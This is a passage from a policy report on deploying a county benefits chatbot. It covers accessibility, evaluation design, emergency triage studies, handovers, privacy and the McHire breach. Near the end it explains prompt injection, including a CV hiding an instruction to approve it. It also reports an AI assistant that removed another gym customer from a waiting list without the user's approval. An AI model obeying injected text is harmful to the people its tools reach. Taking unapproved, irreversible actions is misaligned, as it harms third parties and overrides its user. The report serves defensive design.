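The first fault breaches one of the most basic requirements of the international accessibility guidelines, that everything should work from a keyboard. The Government Digital Service planned to fix it by September 2026, after earlier aiming for June. It had no immediate plans to prioritise the scrolling fault, which the UK regulations did not require it to fix. The team had done other things well, such as making the text box work with enlarged type. The 90% accuracy figure for GOV.UK Chat does not measure whether people can open its links.

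Voice can help people who find reading or typing difficult. Li and colleagues added speech recognition after a pilot in which 12 of 20 patients, mainly older people and those with low literacy, preferred to speak. But speech can be misheard. SNAP's work rule requires 80 hours a month, and "eighty" sounds a lot like "eighteen", so a voice version should repeat every number and date back to the person before using it.

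In their rural pilot, only 4 of 10 people in mountainous areas completed a consultation, because the network was poor. The team then made the chatbot work with weak connections and partly offline. The county should test its chatbot on a cheap phone with a weak signal and on the public library's computers.

The remedy for residents who don't go online is a staffed telephone line and a counter. These residents won't appear in the chatbot's records, so researchers who recruit only from its users will never find out what they need.

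### A study for the county

The county's study should measure whether residents take the right next step. Satisfaction is much easier to measure but can be misleading. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested software that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The staff rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in past cases. But in a randomised comparison, staff who used it did no better and were no faster than colleagues without it. Without that comparison, the state could easily have concluded that the software worked.

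Members of the public can misjudge a chatbot if they go by how it feels to use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), ten laypeople gave medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude similar ratings, while five physicians saw clear differences between them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred advice from ChatGPT to advice from a person, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

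**Recruitment.** An online advertisement will mostly reach people who are comfortable online. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) recruited ten people with experience of SNAP from a Reddit forum, nine of whom had a university degree. The county should instead recruit in its waiting room, at food banks and by letter, in every language its residents commonly speak.

**Tasks.** Caseworkers and legal aid lawyers should write ten situations and agree on the right next step for each. For the retired man, that would be contacting the office before his deadline to report his hours or claim an exemption. Each participant gets two situations. They should receive the documents a resident would have, such as an official letter and two payslips, rather than a summary they could copy into the chatbot. In at least two of the ten situations, the right step should be to do nothing. Otherwise,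 a chatbot that told everyone to ring the office would score 100%.

Participants should use their own phones where possible. Code for America found that people often deal with benefits on public transport, at the playground or in breaks between jobs, so testing in a quiet room on a large screen would make the chatbot seem to work better than it does in everyday use.

Half the participants, chosen at random, should use the chatbot. The other half, the comparison group, should use whatever they would use now, including the county's website and telephone line. Comparing the chatbot with a leaflet that nobody reads would exaggerate its benefits.

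Participants should carry out the step they choose, such as submitting a form on a copy of the website or ringing a test number, because people often don't do what they say they will. The county should record separately how many people did too little and how many did too much. Anyone who gives up or whose chatbot stops responding should count as not having taken the right step. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants when the models failed to reply, which was reasonable for comparing models, but a resident would be left without an answer.

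The number of participants depends on the smallest gap the county wants to be able to find. Suppose it wants to compare chatbot users who are fluent in English with those who are not. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that take the right step, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 7.85 in the formula gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For p₁, the county can use 43%, the share of all participants in Bean and colleagues' study who chose the right level of care, until it has its own figure. To detect a fall to 33%, it needs 7.85 × (0.2451 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.01, or 366 people in each group.

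| Gap to detect | Share in the second group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 23% | 83 |
| 15 points | 28% | 156 |
| 10 points | 33% | 366 |
| 5 points | 38% | 1,510 |

The formula gives the number of people needed rather than the number of tasks, because two answers from the same person are not independent. The county would need 366 fluent speakers and 366 others to use the chatbot, and the same numbers in the comparison group, for a total of 1,464 people. At an assumed $30 each, that is about $44,000, roughly what the chatbot might save in its first month.

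This design can show whether the chatbot helps people overall and whether one language group does much worse with it. It is less reliable for showing whether the chatbot helps one group more than the other, because that means comparing two differences. To detect a 10-point difference in benefit, the county would need about 750 people in each of the four groups, or 3,000 in all. Even if both language groups did equally well in the smaller study, the margin of error would still allow a true gap of about 7 points. The county should publish that margin and not announce that there is no gap.

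A county can watch eight people who use screen readers attempt the tasks, and do the same with people who use only a keyboard, who rely on speech or who read with difficulty. It doesn't need to recruit 366 blind residents, which no county could do. If a fault affects 30% of a group, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight people from that group will run into it. A fault like the one with GOV.UK Chat's links would stop the first keyboard user on an Android phone.

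### What the county owes participants

Many participants will be living on the benefits they are asked about, and some will arrive with an urgent problem. The county should tell them in plain language, in writing or aloud, what the study involves and that the chatbot may be wrong. It should promise that nothing they do in the study will affect their benefits, and keep its records separate from their case files. They must be able to stop at any time and still get paid. Bean and colleagues paid the people whose sessions failed, and used invented scenarios partly to avoid putting anyone at risk.

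Even with invented scenarios, a participant may hear something about the time limit that also seems to apply to them, go home and act on it. Before participants in any group leave, a member of staff should go through the right answers with them and offer each person an appointment with a caseworker about their own situation.

The payment should cover travel, childcare and an interpreter as well as people's time. The county should also check beforehand how SNAP treats it. The programme can count a cash gift from a relative as income, so paying people to test a benefits chatbot might reduce their benefits.

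## Emergencies and passing the user to a person

Late on a Friday evening, a resident of the invented county asks the benefits chatbot whether she has to reapply for health coverage that stopped last week. She says she has type 1 diabetes, ran out of insulin on Wednesday and keeps vomiting. She may have diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without hospital treatment, and she needs to go to an emergency department before she reapplies. The approved documents cover reapplying, and a tester would mark an answer that explained only that as correct.

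When someone is in danger, the chatbot has to complete five steps:

1. Recognise the danger, even in a message that is mainly about something else or about another person.
2. Say something safe.
3. Connect the person to someone who can help.
4. Pass on what the person wrote, so that they don't have to repeat it.
5. Confirm that someone has taken over.

The safe reply should be fixed text that staff have written with a clinician, not text generated by the model. It should begin: "Call 911 or go to the nearest emergency department now. The hospital has to examine you even if you have no insurance." For someone thinking about suicide, it should give 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The chatbot can't call for the user, so it should show a number she can tap and alert a member of staff. That person should see her own words, since the model's summary might leave out the insulin. If nobody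 replies within, say, two minutes, the alert should go to someone else.

The county's chatbot should not try to judge how urgent a medical problem is, because even a chatbot built for health questions has had trouble doing so.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results.

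The researchers ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had offered false reassurance or a false alarm. This produced 960 answers. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care, which the researchers compared with the judgement of three doctors. In half the cases, the doctors accepted only one level:

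| Right level of care | Cases | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of its answers about emergencies (33 of 64), which told people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice was overly urgent in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home, though it mostly suggested an ordinary appointment and never the emergency department. In one asthma case, it identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

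In borderline cases, 13% of answers changed when friends or family offered reassurance or expressed alarm, compared with 3% when they did not. The study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference by race or sex.

The researchers also collected 224 answers to 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner linking to the 988 lifeline, but did so in only 4 of the 14 cases. For a patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", because they appeared more reliably for people who had not described how they might harm themselves.

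The county can test for this fault by supplementing each crisis message in its test set with details that residents often include, such as a case number, a rent figure or a payslip. The alert should appear every time.

The 52% figure is less reliable than 64 emergency answers would normally make it, because they all came from four cases of asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis. The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma answers but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis answers. It under-triaged none in another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, and including those would lower the rate to 17%. A reviewer raised much the same objection before publication (*Peer Review File*, 2026), and added that the 960 answers were not really 960 separate tests, since changing details such as race rarely changed the result.

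The 52% and 17% figures depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so they can't be used to estimate how many real emergencies the chatbot would miss. The study shows that a chatbot can recognise every stroke in a test and still tell most people with one kind of severe asthma attack to wait a day.

### Whether the answer format caused the failures

OpenAI welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people use the product. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), OpenAI argued that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving safety before a wider release. It also told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that it continuously updates the model.

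The researchers' instructions did rule out follow-up questions. They told the chatbot to pick a level even if it would normally ask for more information. To find out how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models in four formats. These are the results for the four emergency cases:

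| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | A letter only | 21% |

Free-text answers had the worst results, but much of that comes from the scoring. Every free-text answer marked as under-triage told the patient to get seen the same day, often adding that they should go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test was high. The markers had to assign each of these answers one of the four levels and chose "within 24–48 hours".

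In an earlier experiment with an asthma case of their own, the researchers found the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers and in none of the 25 where it had to choose a lettered option. Two other models showed a similar gap, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In the first version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the format, "not model capability", drove the failures. In the current version, they claim only that both can matter.

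So the required format can create failures or hide them. It isn't clear how many of ChatGPT Health's failures the format explains, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product. The asthma case without test results went badly in every format. The doctor who checked a sample of answers thought "within 24–48 hours" was appropriate for that case, so part of the disagreement is between doctors.

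OpenAI's point about conversations is reasonable, but Bean and colleagues' participants often left out important symptoms even in conversation. Lin concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots need to get much better at asking the right questions. A fairer test would script the patient's replies in advance, let the chatbot ask any questions, and then score its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field.

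Later models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each figure is based on 50 answers.

The conditional answers, such as "Check your ketones, and go to hospital if they are high", may be sensible medical advice, but a frightened person might not read to the end of the sentence. The fixed text for the county's benefits office should therefore contain no conditions.

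### How many alerts the county would get

Suppose that 120 of the county's 60,000 monthly conversations, or one in 500, involve an emergency. This assumption is plausible. Medical Economics reports OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so that is about one user in 800, not counting medical emergencies or violence at home.

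The county adds a detector, software that reads each message and raises an alert if someone seems to be in danger. It catches 114 of the 120 emergencies (95%) and misses six. It also wrongly flags about 1,198 of the other 59,880 conversations (2%). Staff therefore receive roughly 1,310 alerts a month, and only about one in 12 is real.

Making the detector more or less sensitive changes both numbers. The other two settings in this table are also invented, and the last column is based on five minutes to check each alert.

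| Emergencies caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alerts a month | Emergencies missed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 216 | 24 | 18 |
| 95% | 2% | 1,312 | 6 | 109 |
| 99% | 10% | 6,107 | 1 | 509 |

Moving from the first setting to the middle one catches 18 more people and adds about 60 false alarms for each of them. Moving from the middle to the last catches about five more and adds about 1,000 false alarms for each. Those extra alarms might save a life, but staff who see 50 false alarms for every real one will start to skim. Even at the middle setting, if tired staff wrongly dismissed one real alert in ten, they would miss 11 people, almost twice as many as the detector misses.

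The county can avoid some of this trade-off by using two thresholds. A sensitive one would make the chatbot show the emergency numbers, since an unnecessary line of text takes most people only a few seconds to read. A stricter one would alert staff, who should try to contact the person before they consider sending police or an ambulance, because most alerts will be false and an unexpected police visit can be dangerous too.

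Checking 1,312 alerts takes 109 hours a month, less than one full-time job. But someone has to be available for all 168 hours of the week, so the county would need at least five people on a rota. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Medical Economics. If the county's emergencies followed the same pattern, 84 of the 120 would occur then. A small county could pay an existing 24-hour service to take the alerts. If it can't arrange that, the chatbot must say plainly that no member of staff is reading the messages, and give the phone numbers of services that are open.

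There is evidence against setting the threshold by asking the language model how sure it is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases. In 23 of 415 answers to emergency cases (5.5%), the chatbot rated the case as less urgent than it was, and it reported high confidence in all 23. The chatbots had often identified that the person was deteriorating but did not rate the case as an emergency because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. The county's test messages should therefore include some from people who say nothing about suicide but can no longer keep themselves safe.

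In that study, 97% of the errors overestimated urgency. This is safer than underestimating it, but it would add to the false alarms. The messages also contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, so a detector may do worse with a resident who types only "can't do this anymore".

The county also has to check the supplier's claim that the detector catches 95% of emergencies. If the detector catches 57 of 60 test emergencies, its true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 99%, which would mean missing between one and 17 people a month.

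### Social Security's telephone agent

Most people who need a member of staff have a question that the chatbot can't answer and are not in danger. They need an easy way to reach someone who can help. The best-documented example is the US Social Security Administration, which in April 2025 put an AI telephone agent on its national helpline for people who receive retirement and disability benefits.

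Callers to the Social Security Administration can ask for a member of staff by saying "agent", according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. But KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that John McGing, a former agency employee, had trouble reaching a person when he called on his son's behalf about avoiding overpayments. The software kept giving him canned answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He got through only after the software seemed to malfunction. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's former chief information officer, said her team had worked on a similar system but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it before launch.

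AARP, which represents older Americans, made about 25 informal test calls and found that the telephone agent sometimes confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with little money. Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, said the agent had treated some clients' questions as answered and disconnected them, but that it had improved dramatically since its launch.

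The SSA Office of the Inspector General's audit, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), counts about 94 million calls to the agency's helpline in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 35 million and staff handled 33 million. Callers abandoned 23 million, and another 3 million got a busy signal.

The auditors found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved, and the Social Security Administration (2025) presented the audit as confirmation of its success. But the main published figure, the "average speed of answer", counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September 2025 it was 7 minutes, while people who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes and people who chose a callback waited 62. Over the year, 72% of the callers who spoke to staff did so through a callback. If the share was the same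 in September, the average wait was about 50 minutes. Waiting for a callback is easier than staying on hold, but someone who rings during a lunch break may not be able to answer an hour later.

The agency also cancelled any callbacks it had not made by the end of the day. Those callers had done what the system asked and may have thought they were still in the queue.

It is even harder to tell how well the automation worked. The agency served 65% more callers than in the previous year. According to the audit's figures, automated calls rose from about 4 million to 35 million, while the number that staff answered fell from roughly 37 million to 33 million. Since staff answered fewer calls, the increase is an improvement only if the automated answers helped. In a post-call survey, 87% of respondents said that the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but the survey excluded people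 who had dealt only with automation. The published figures don't separate automated callers who got what they needed in two minutes from those who gave up, as many bank customers did with the chatbots that the CFPB investigated.

Adding people had a quicker and clearer effect. In July 2025 the agency moved about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the helpline, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. The auditors did not examine the effect on queues in the local offices.

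Michigan Public (2025) reported that the agency was sending some callers to employees who had no authority over their cases. The agency first denied the problem, then acknowledged it and announced a fix. By October 2026 it reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year, with automation handling 40% of calls (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026)). But in a June 2026 survey of claimants' advocates, *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a respondent from Vermont wrote that waits might be shorter but "callers are not getting help once they get through". The survey can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the county should measure how long it takes a resident to reach someone who can deal with their case.

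### Hand-overs at the county

Residents should never have to guess a password such as "agent". The chatbot needs a button on every screen that says "Talk to a person", and it should respond in the same way to any message that means this, in any language it accepts. It should also offer a hand-over without waiting for a request when:

- it has declined two questions in a row, or the resident has asked the same thing twice
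- the resident disputes a decision
- a deadline falls within the next few days
- the approved documents don't cover the question
- the resident seems confused or upset

The chatbot should not end a conversation because it judges that it has answered the question. Only the resident knows that.

When the office is closed, the chatbot should say when it opens and let the resident book a call. The booking must stay in the system until a caseworker has spoken to the resident or made several attempts on different days. If a deadline will pass before the office opens, the chatbot should explain how to file alone and record when the resident asked for help.

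Hand-overs work only if there are enough advisers to take them. If the county has 200 hand-overs a day at 12 minutes each, they take 40 hours, which would fill an eight-hour day for five advisers. But advisers can't spend the whole day in conversations, and residents don't arrive at regular intervals. Call centres therefore plan for a lower occupancy, the share of working time that advisers spend on conversations. At 80% occupancy, the county needs 50 hours of staff time, or 6.25 advisers, which means seven.

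A standard queueing formula, which assumes that residents arrive at random but at a steady average rate, shows how much each adviser matters:

| Advisers | Occupancy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Grows all day |
| 6 | 83% | 7 minutes |
| 7 | 71% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 63% | 40 seconds |

Real demand is less steady. If hand-overs came in 50% faster on the morning after the county sent out renewal letters, seven advisers could not keep up. If 30 of the 200 residents needed an interpreter and their conversations took twice as long, the county would need an eighth adviser to stay at 80% occupancy. The county should also book sign language interpreters. Senator Elizabeth Warren told KFF Health News that Social Security's telephone agent had made it nearly impossible for callers to get an American Sign Language interpreter or a translator.

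### A right to reach a person

Some people want the law to guarantee access to a human. The Biden administration's one-button plan for banks was a step toward this, as is California's 15-minute rule.

The case for a right to reach a person is strongest where people can't switch to another provider, as with a benefits office. The right also protects people whose problems nobody foresaw, since designers can write handover triggers only for the failures they have imagined.

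The objection is cost. Social Security had about 4,500 people on average answering its helpline, according to staff numbers that the auditors did not verify, and each handled about 7,300 calls in the year. At that rate, answering the 35 million automated calls as well would have taken about 4,800 more people, more than doubling the workforce. That is an upper limit, because many callers only wanted a form or a replacement card and would not have asked for a person. If a fifth of the automated callers had asked, the agency would have needed about 950 more people.

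Seven advisers, at an assumed $70,000 a year each, would cost the county about $41,000 a month, almost all of the $42,000 a month that the chatbot might save. If a legal right doubled the number of hand-overs, the county would need 13 advisers at 80% occupancy, and they would cost far more than the savings. This comparison somewhat overstates the added cost, since many of these residents would otherwise have telephoned, and the county would have paid for that time anyway. Even so, a chatbot with proper hand-over may not save money.

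A longer queue can also hurt the people who most need help, because someone whose benefits have stopped may have to wait behind people asking about opening hours. The county could let residents join the queue immediately and keep using the chatbot while they wait. Residents who get their answer could then leave the queue, and nobody would have to prove they need a caseworker before joining it.

On balance, the right is worth having for consequential uses if it guarantees more than a telephone number. Social Security's callers could already ask for an agent, but in September 2025 many waited an hour for a callback. A useful right would set a maximum wait, require that the person who answers can open the file and act on it, and carry unanswered requests over to the next day. California's 15 minutes is a sensible target during opening hours, and on the county's assumptions seven advisers could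 usually meet it. If the county can afford only five, it should reduce the number of topics the chatbot handles until five are enough, and keep the button visible.

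## Personal data, security and actions taken for the user

Suppose a woman in the invented county types this to the benefits chatbot: "My brother moved in with us in March after he lost his job. Do I have to tell you? I'm on SNAP, and I'm off work with seizures." In trying to follow the rules, she has told the county about her health, her work and a change in her household that could affect her benefits.

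### Where one message goes

The reviewers should ask the team to list every copy of that message. For each copy they need to know whether the service needs it, who can read it, how long it lasts, whether anyone can train a model on it and whether anyone can use it against her. An invented first draft of the list might look like this:

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history on her phone or a library computer | Anyone who uses the device | Until someone clears it |
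| Web server log, with her internet address | County IT staff | 120 days |
| Supplier's system, including the language model | Supplier's engineers | "As needed to improve the service" |
| Conversation log | Staff who check answers | 12 months |
| Note to a caseworker after a hand-over | Anyone with access to her case file | As long as the file |

The supplier's entry, "improve the service", is the worst because it could mean that an engineer repairs a faulty search or that the supplier trains its next model on her message. The contract should allow the repair, prohibit the training and also bind the company that provides the model. The UK's Government Communications Service has a term like this for its staff tool, GCS Assist. It bars Amazon and Anthropic from training language models on the data. How long data is kept can also depend on the type of account. Defra's *ChatGPT*, guidance from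 the UK's environment department, explains that OpenAI kept conversations from free and Plus accounts indefinitely while chat history was on, but let Enterprise customers set their own period.

It is better still if the model's maker never receives the message. GOV.UK Chat runs a Claude model inside a cloud account that the government controls. The Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, states that Anthropic, Claude's maker, has no access to the data.

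GOV.UK Chat also tries to keep some personal details out of its log. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the system's official record, software looks for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects any question that contains one. This filter is simple and worth having, but the woman's message would pass because "seizures" matches none of these patterns. Rejecting questions could also be dangerous in the county, because someone in crisis might type a phone number to be reached on. The county should run its emergency detector before the filter, and the filter should blank out the number and let the chatbot answer the rest.

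The Alaska Court System tells users of its probate chatbot not to enter their names, addresses, banking information or Social Security numbers. That works for many questions, but the woman can't ask hers without mentioning her brother.

Choosing how long to keep the conversation log is harder, because residents benefit from both long and short periods. The retired man would need the transcript when his benefits stopped, at least three months later. But a 12-month log holds 720,000 conversations. If one in 500 involves an emergency, as assumed earlier, 1,440 come from people in danger. Keeping the log for six months would halve those numbers and still leave the retired man about three months to complain. The county could also let residents save their own copies.

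Staff who check answers rarely need to know who asked, so they should see conversations without names. GOV.UK Chat's managers record every time staff use the system for reading conversations. The county should do the same, since an employee might be tempted to look up a neighbour.

Users can clear their GOV.UK Chat history from their phones, but a copy stays on the government's servers for 12 months. If the county's chatbot works this way, the button for clearing history shouldn't be labelled "Delete".

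### When a question becomes evidence

The county's own fraud investigator may be the person who could do the woman the most harm by reading her message. GOV.UK Chat's privacy notice allows the Government Digital Service to share data when the law requires it, "for example, by court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime". That clause is ordinary for a service that explains government guidance, but a benefits office that copied it might let investigators search the log for everyone who mentioned a relative moving in. The woman's message doesn't show that she has broken a rule, because her brother may not belong to her SNAP household if he buys and cooks his own food.

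There is a case for letting investigators read residents' questions to the chatbot, because the benefits are public money and a caseworker who heard the same thing by telephone might well make a note of it. But the caseworker could ask about the food before writing anything down. If residents learned that a question could start an investigation, they would stop asking, and more of them would break the rules by accident.

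Erickson would hold chatbot companies to a similar standard, barring them from using what people confide in ways that harm them, with exceptions such as criminal investigations. The county should prohibit searching the log to check eligibility, release conversations only when the law compels it to, and tell residents about both rules. If its lawyers conclude that it can't promise this, the opening message has to warn people of that before they type anything.

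Courts can compel disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) describes a case in which FBI agents found 31 documents that a defendant had generated with Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect them. Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) gives as one reason that Claude is not a lawyer. A resident who tried out her appeal on the county's chatbot would be in an even weaker position, because she would be showing her arguments to the office she was appealing against.

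A lawsuit that has nothing to do with residents can also override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the court ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the judge ended this duty in October, with some exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that in December she refused to reconsider an order to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. Removing a name does not always hide a person, since someone on the woman's street could probably recognise her from the seizures and the brother who arrived in March. The contract should therefore require the supplier to tell the county immediately about any order that covers the county's data.

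### Why people tell a chatbot more than a form

The chatbot gave the woman an empty text box instead of a form field for the number of people in her home, and she explained her situation as she might to a person.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots, most of which the researchers had instructed to ask for personal details. Over 90% of the people who talked to the two most successful chatbots disclosed something. A separate group of 50 saw an optional form that promised a more personal chat in return. Only 24% entered anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false information.

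This comparison exaggerates the effect of conversation alone. Chatbots without the special instructions seldom asked for personal details and received few. The form group was also small and came later. A finding about chatbots that offered sympathy and told short stories about other people is more useful to the county. They obtained much more personal information than the ordinary chatbots did, yet people trusted them about as much. The county wants its chatbot to be friendly and to ask follow-up questions, and both could draw out more information than the county needs. Each question should therefore concern a fact that the rule depends on. The chatbot may ask whether the brother buys his own food, but not why he lost his job.

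People may also worry less about a machine's opinion of them. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* found that people admitted to more embarrassing behaviour in text than by voice, and to automated interviewers than to human ones. But when *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) asked people whom they would rather tell, 44 saw no great difference, 14 found a chatbot easier and 6 preferred a person.

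Some people misjudge how private a chatbot conversation is. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the chat felt private. However, the confidentiality rules that bind clinicians did not apply. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them. Withholding a name protects them less than they may expect if the service stores an IP address or a login with the conversation.

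Asking for consent doesn't adequately protect people who have no easy alternative to the chatbot. GOV.UK Chat relies on users' consent as its legal basis, and Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* describe the chatbot as optional. Relying on consent is reasonable when people can find the same guidance by searching. But a resident who needs food and would otherwise spend an hour on hold may click "I agree" whatever the notice contains.

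The county should therefore collect only what it needs to answer her and keep the service safe. It should let people ask about rules without logging in. If it wants to use conversations for research, it can ask her after she has her answer, when she has nothing to lose by refusing.

### McHire

These rules protect the woman only if the supplier prevents unauthorized access to the log. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees used McHire, a recruitment platform where applicants talked to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. Olivia collected each applicant's contact details and available shifts, then directed the applicant to a personality test.

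In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the platform, as they recount in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*. They tried to redirect Olivia with hostile text and failed, apparently because it could send only preset replies. They then noticed a login link for Paradox staff and logged in with 123456 as both username and password.

The researchers were now administrators of a test restaurant. When they opened an application they had submitted themselves, their browser requested it from the server by number, about 64,185,742. They tried a lower number and received a real applicant's details, because the server had not checked whether their account was allowed to see that record. The data included names, email and home addresses, phone numbers and what applicants had entered, along with a token that would have let the researchers log in as an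 applicant and read the chat.

Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox disputed this in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), saying that most of the chat records contained no personal information and that the researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which identified a candidate. It also said that nobody else had used the account, which had been idle since 2019, and that no Social Security numbers were exposed.

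The researchers' figure of 64 million seems to come from the record number, which would count chats, not people. It is a fair estimate of the number of accessible records, but the number of people is unknown. Seven records are too few to determine it, and Paradox didn't publish a figure. If only a tenth of the records held personal details, that would still be 6.4 million records. The company's "five" is the number of candidates whose details the researchers viewed, and it is small because they stopped opening records.

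Paradox disabled the password less than two hours after the researchers reported it. But the researchers had to email people at random because the company had published no address for security reports.

Asking for the supplier's certificates would not have revealed the problem. Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for two demanding security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II (Krebs on Security, 2025). Paradox said it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. Later penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, also missed the fault. Krebs found that malware had separately stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer in Vietnam, who had used the same seven-digit password for several large clients' accounts. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

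Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* quotes the consultant Tony Smales, who held Paradox responsible for the account but thought McDonald's should have demanded proof before launch that no default passwords remained. The county should ask its supplier for:

- a list of every account that can reach residents' records, including test and contractors' accounts, with the date of its last use
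- a second login check, such as a code from a phone, on all of them
- a demonstration that changing a record number does not open someone else's record
- the full report of the latest penetration test, including what the testers left out
- proof that the supplier deletes old conversations on schedule
- a public address for reporting faults

### How hostile text redirects a chatbot

Olivia's replies were preset, so the researchers had few ways to redirect it. A chatbot that writes its own replies is easier to redirect through prompt injection, which uses text to make it abandon its instructions. A user can type the text, or someone can hide it in a document that the chatbot will read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for the software to approve it.

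David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that by keeping commands and data separate. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the resident's question and any documents as one stream of text, and predicts what should come next. Nothing in the model enforces a distinction between instructions and information, so David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent these attacks completely. Blocking suspicious phrases doesn't help much because an attacker can always reword them.

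The risk therefore depends mostly on what a redirected chatbot could do. The county's chatbot can read only approved public documents, so an attacker would mostly get an embarrassing reply. The same is true of GOV.UK Chat, which is one reason its record of blocking every known misuse attempt is little evidence about the security of chatbots that can take actions. If the county's chatbot could open case files, an attacker might get the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. If it could also change payments, the attacker might take that person's benefits. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can.

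A chatbot that takes actions for a user can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. It reserved them earlier than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

### From answering questions to filing applications

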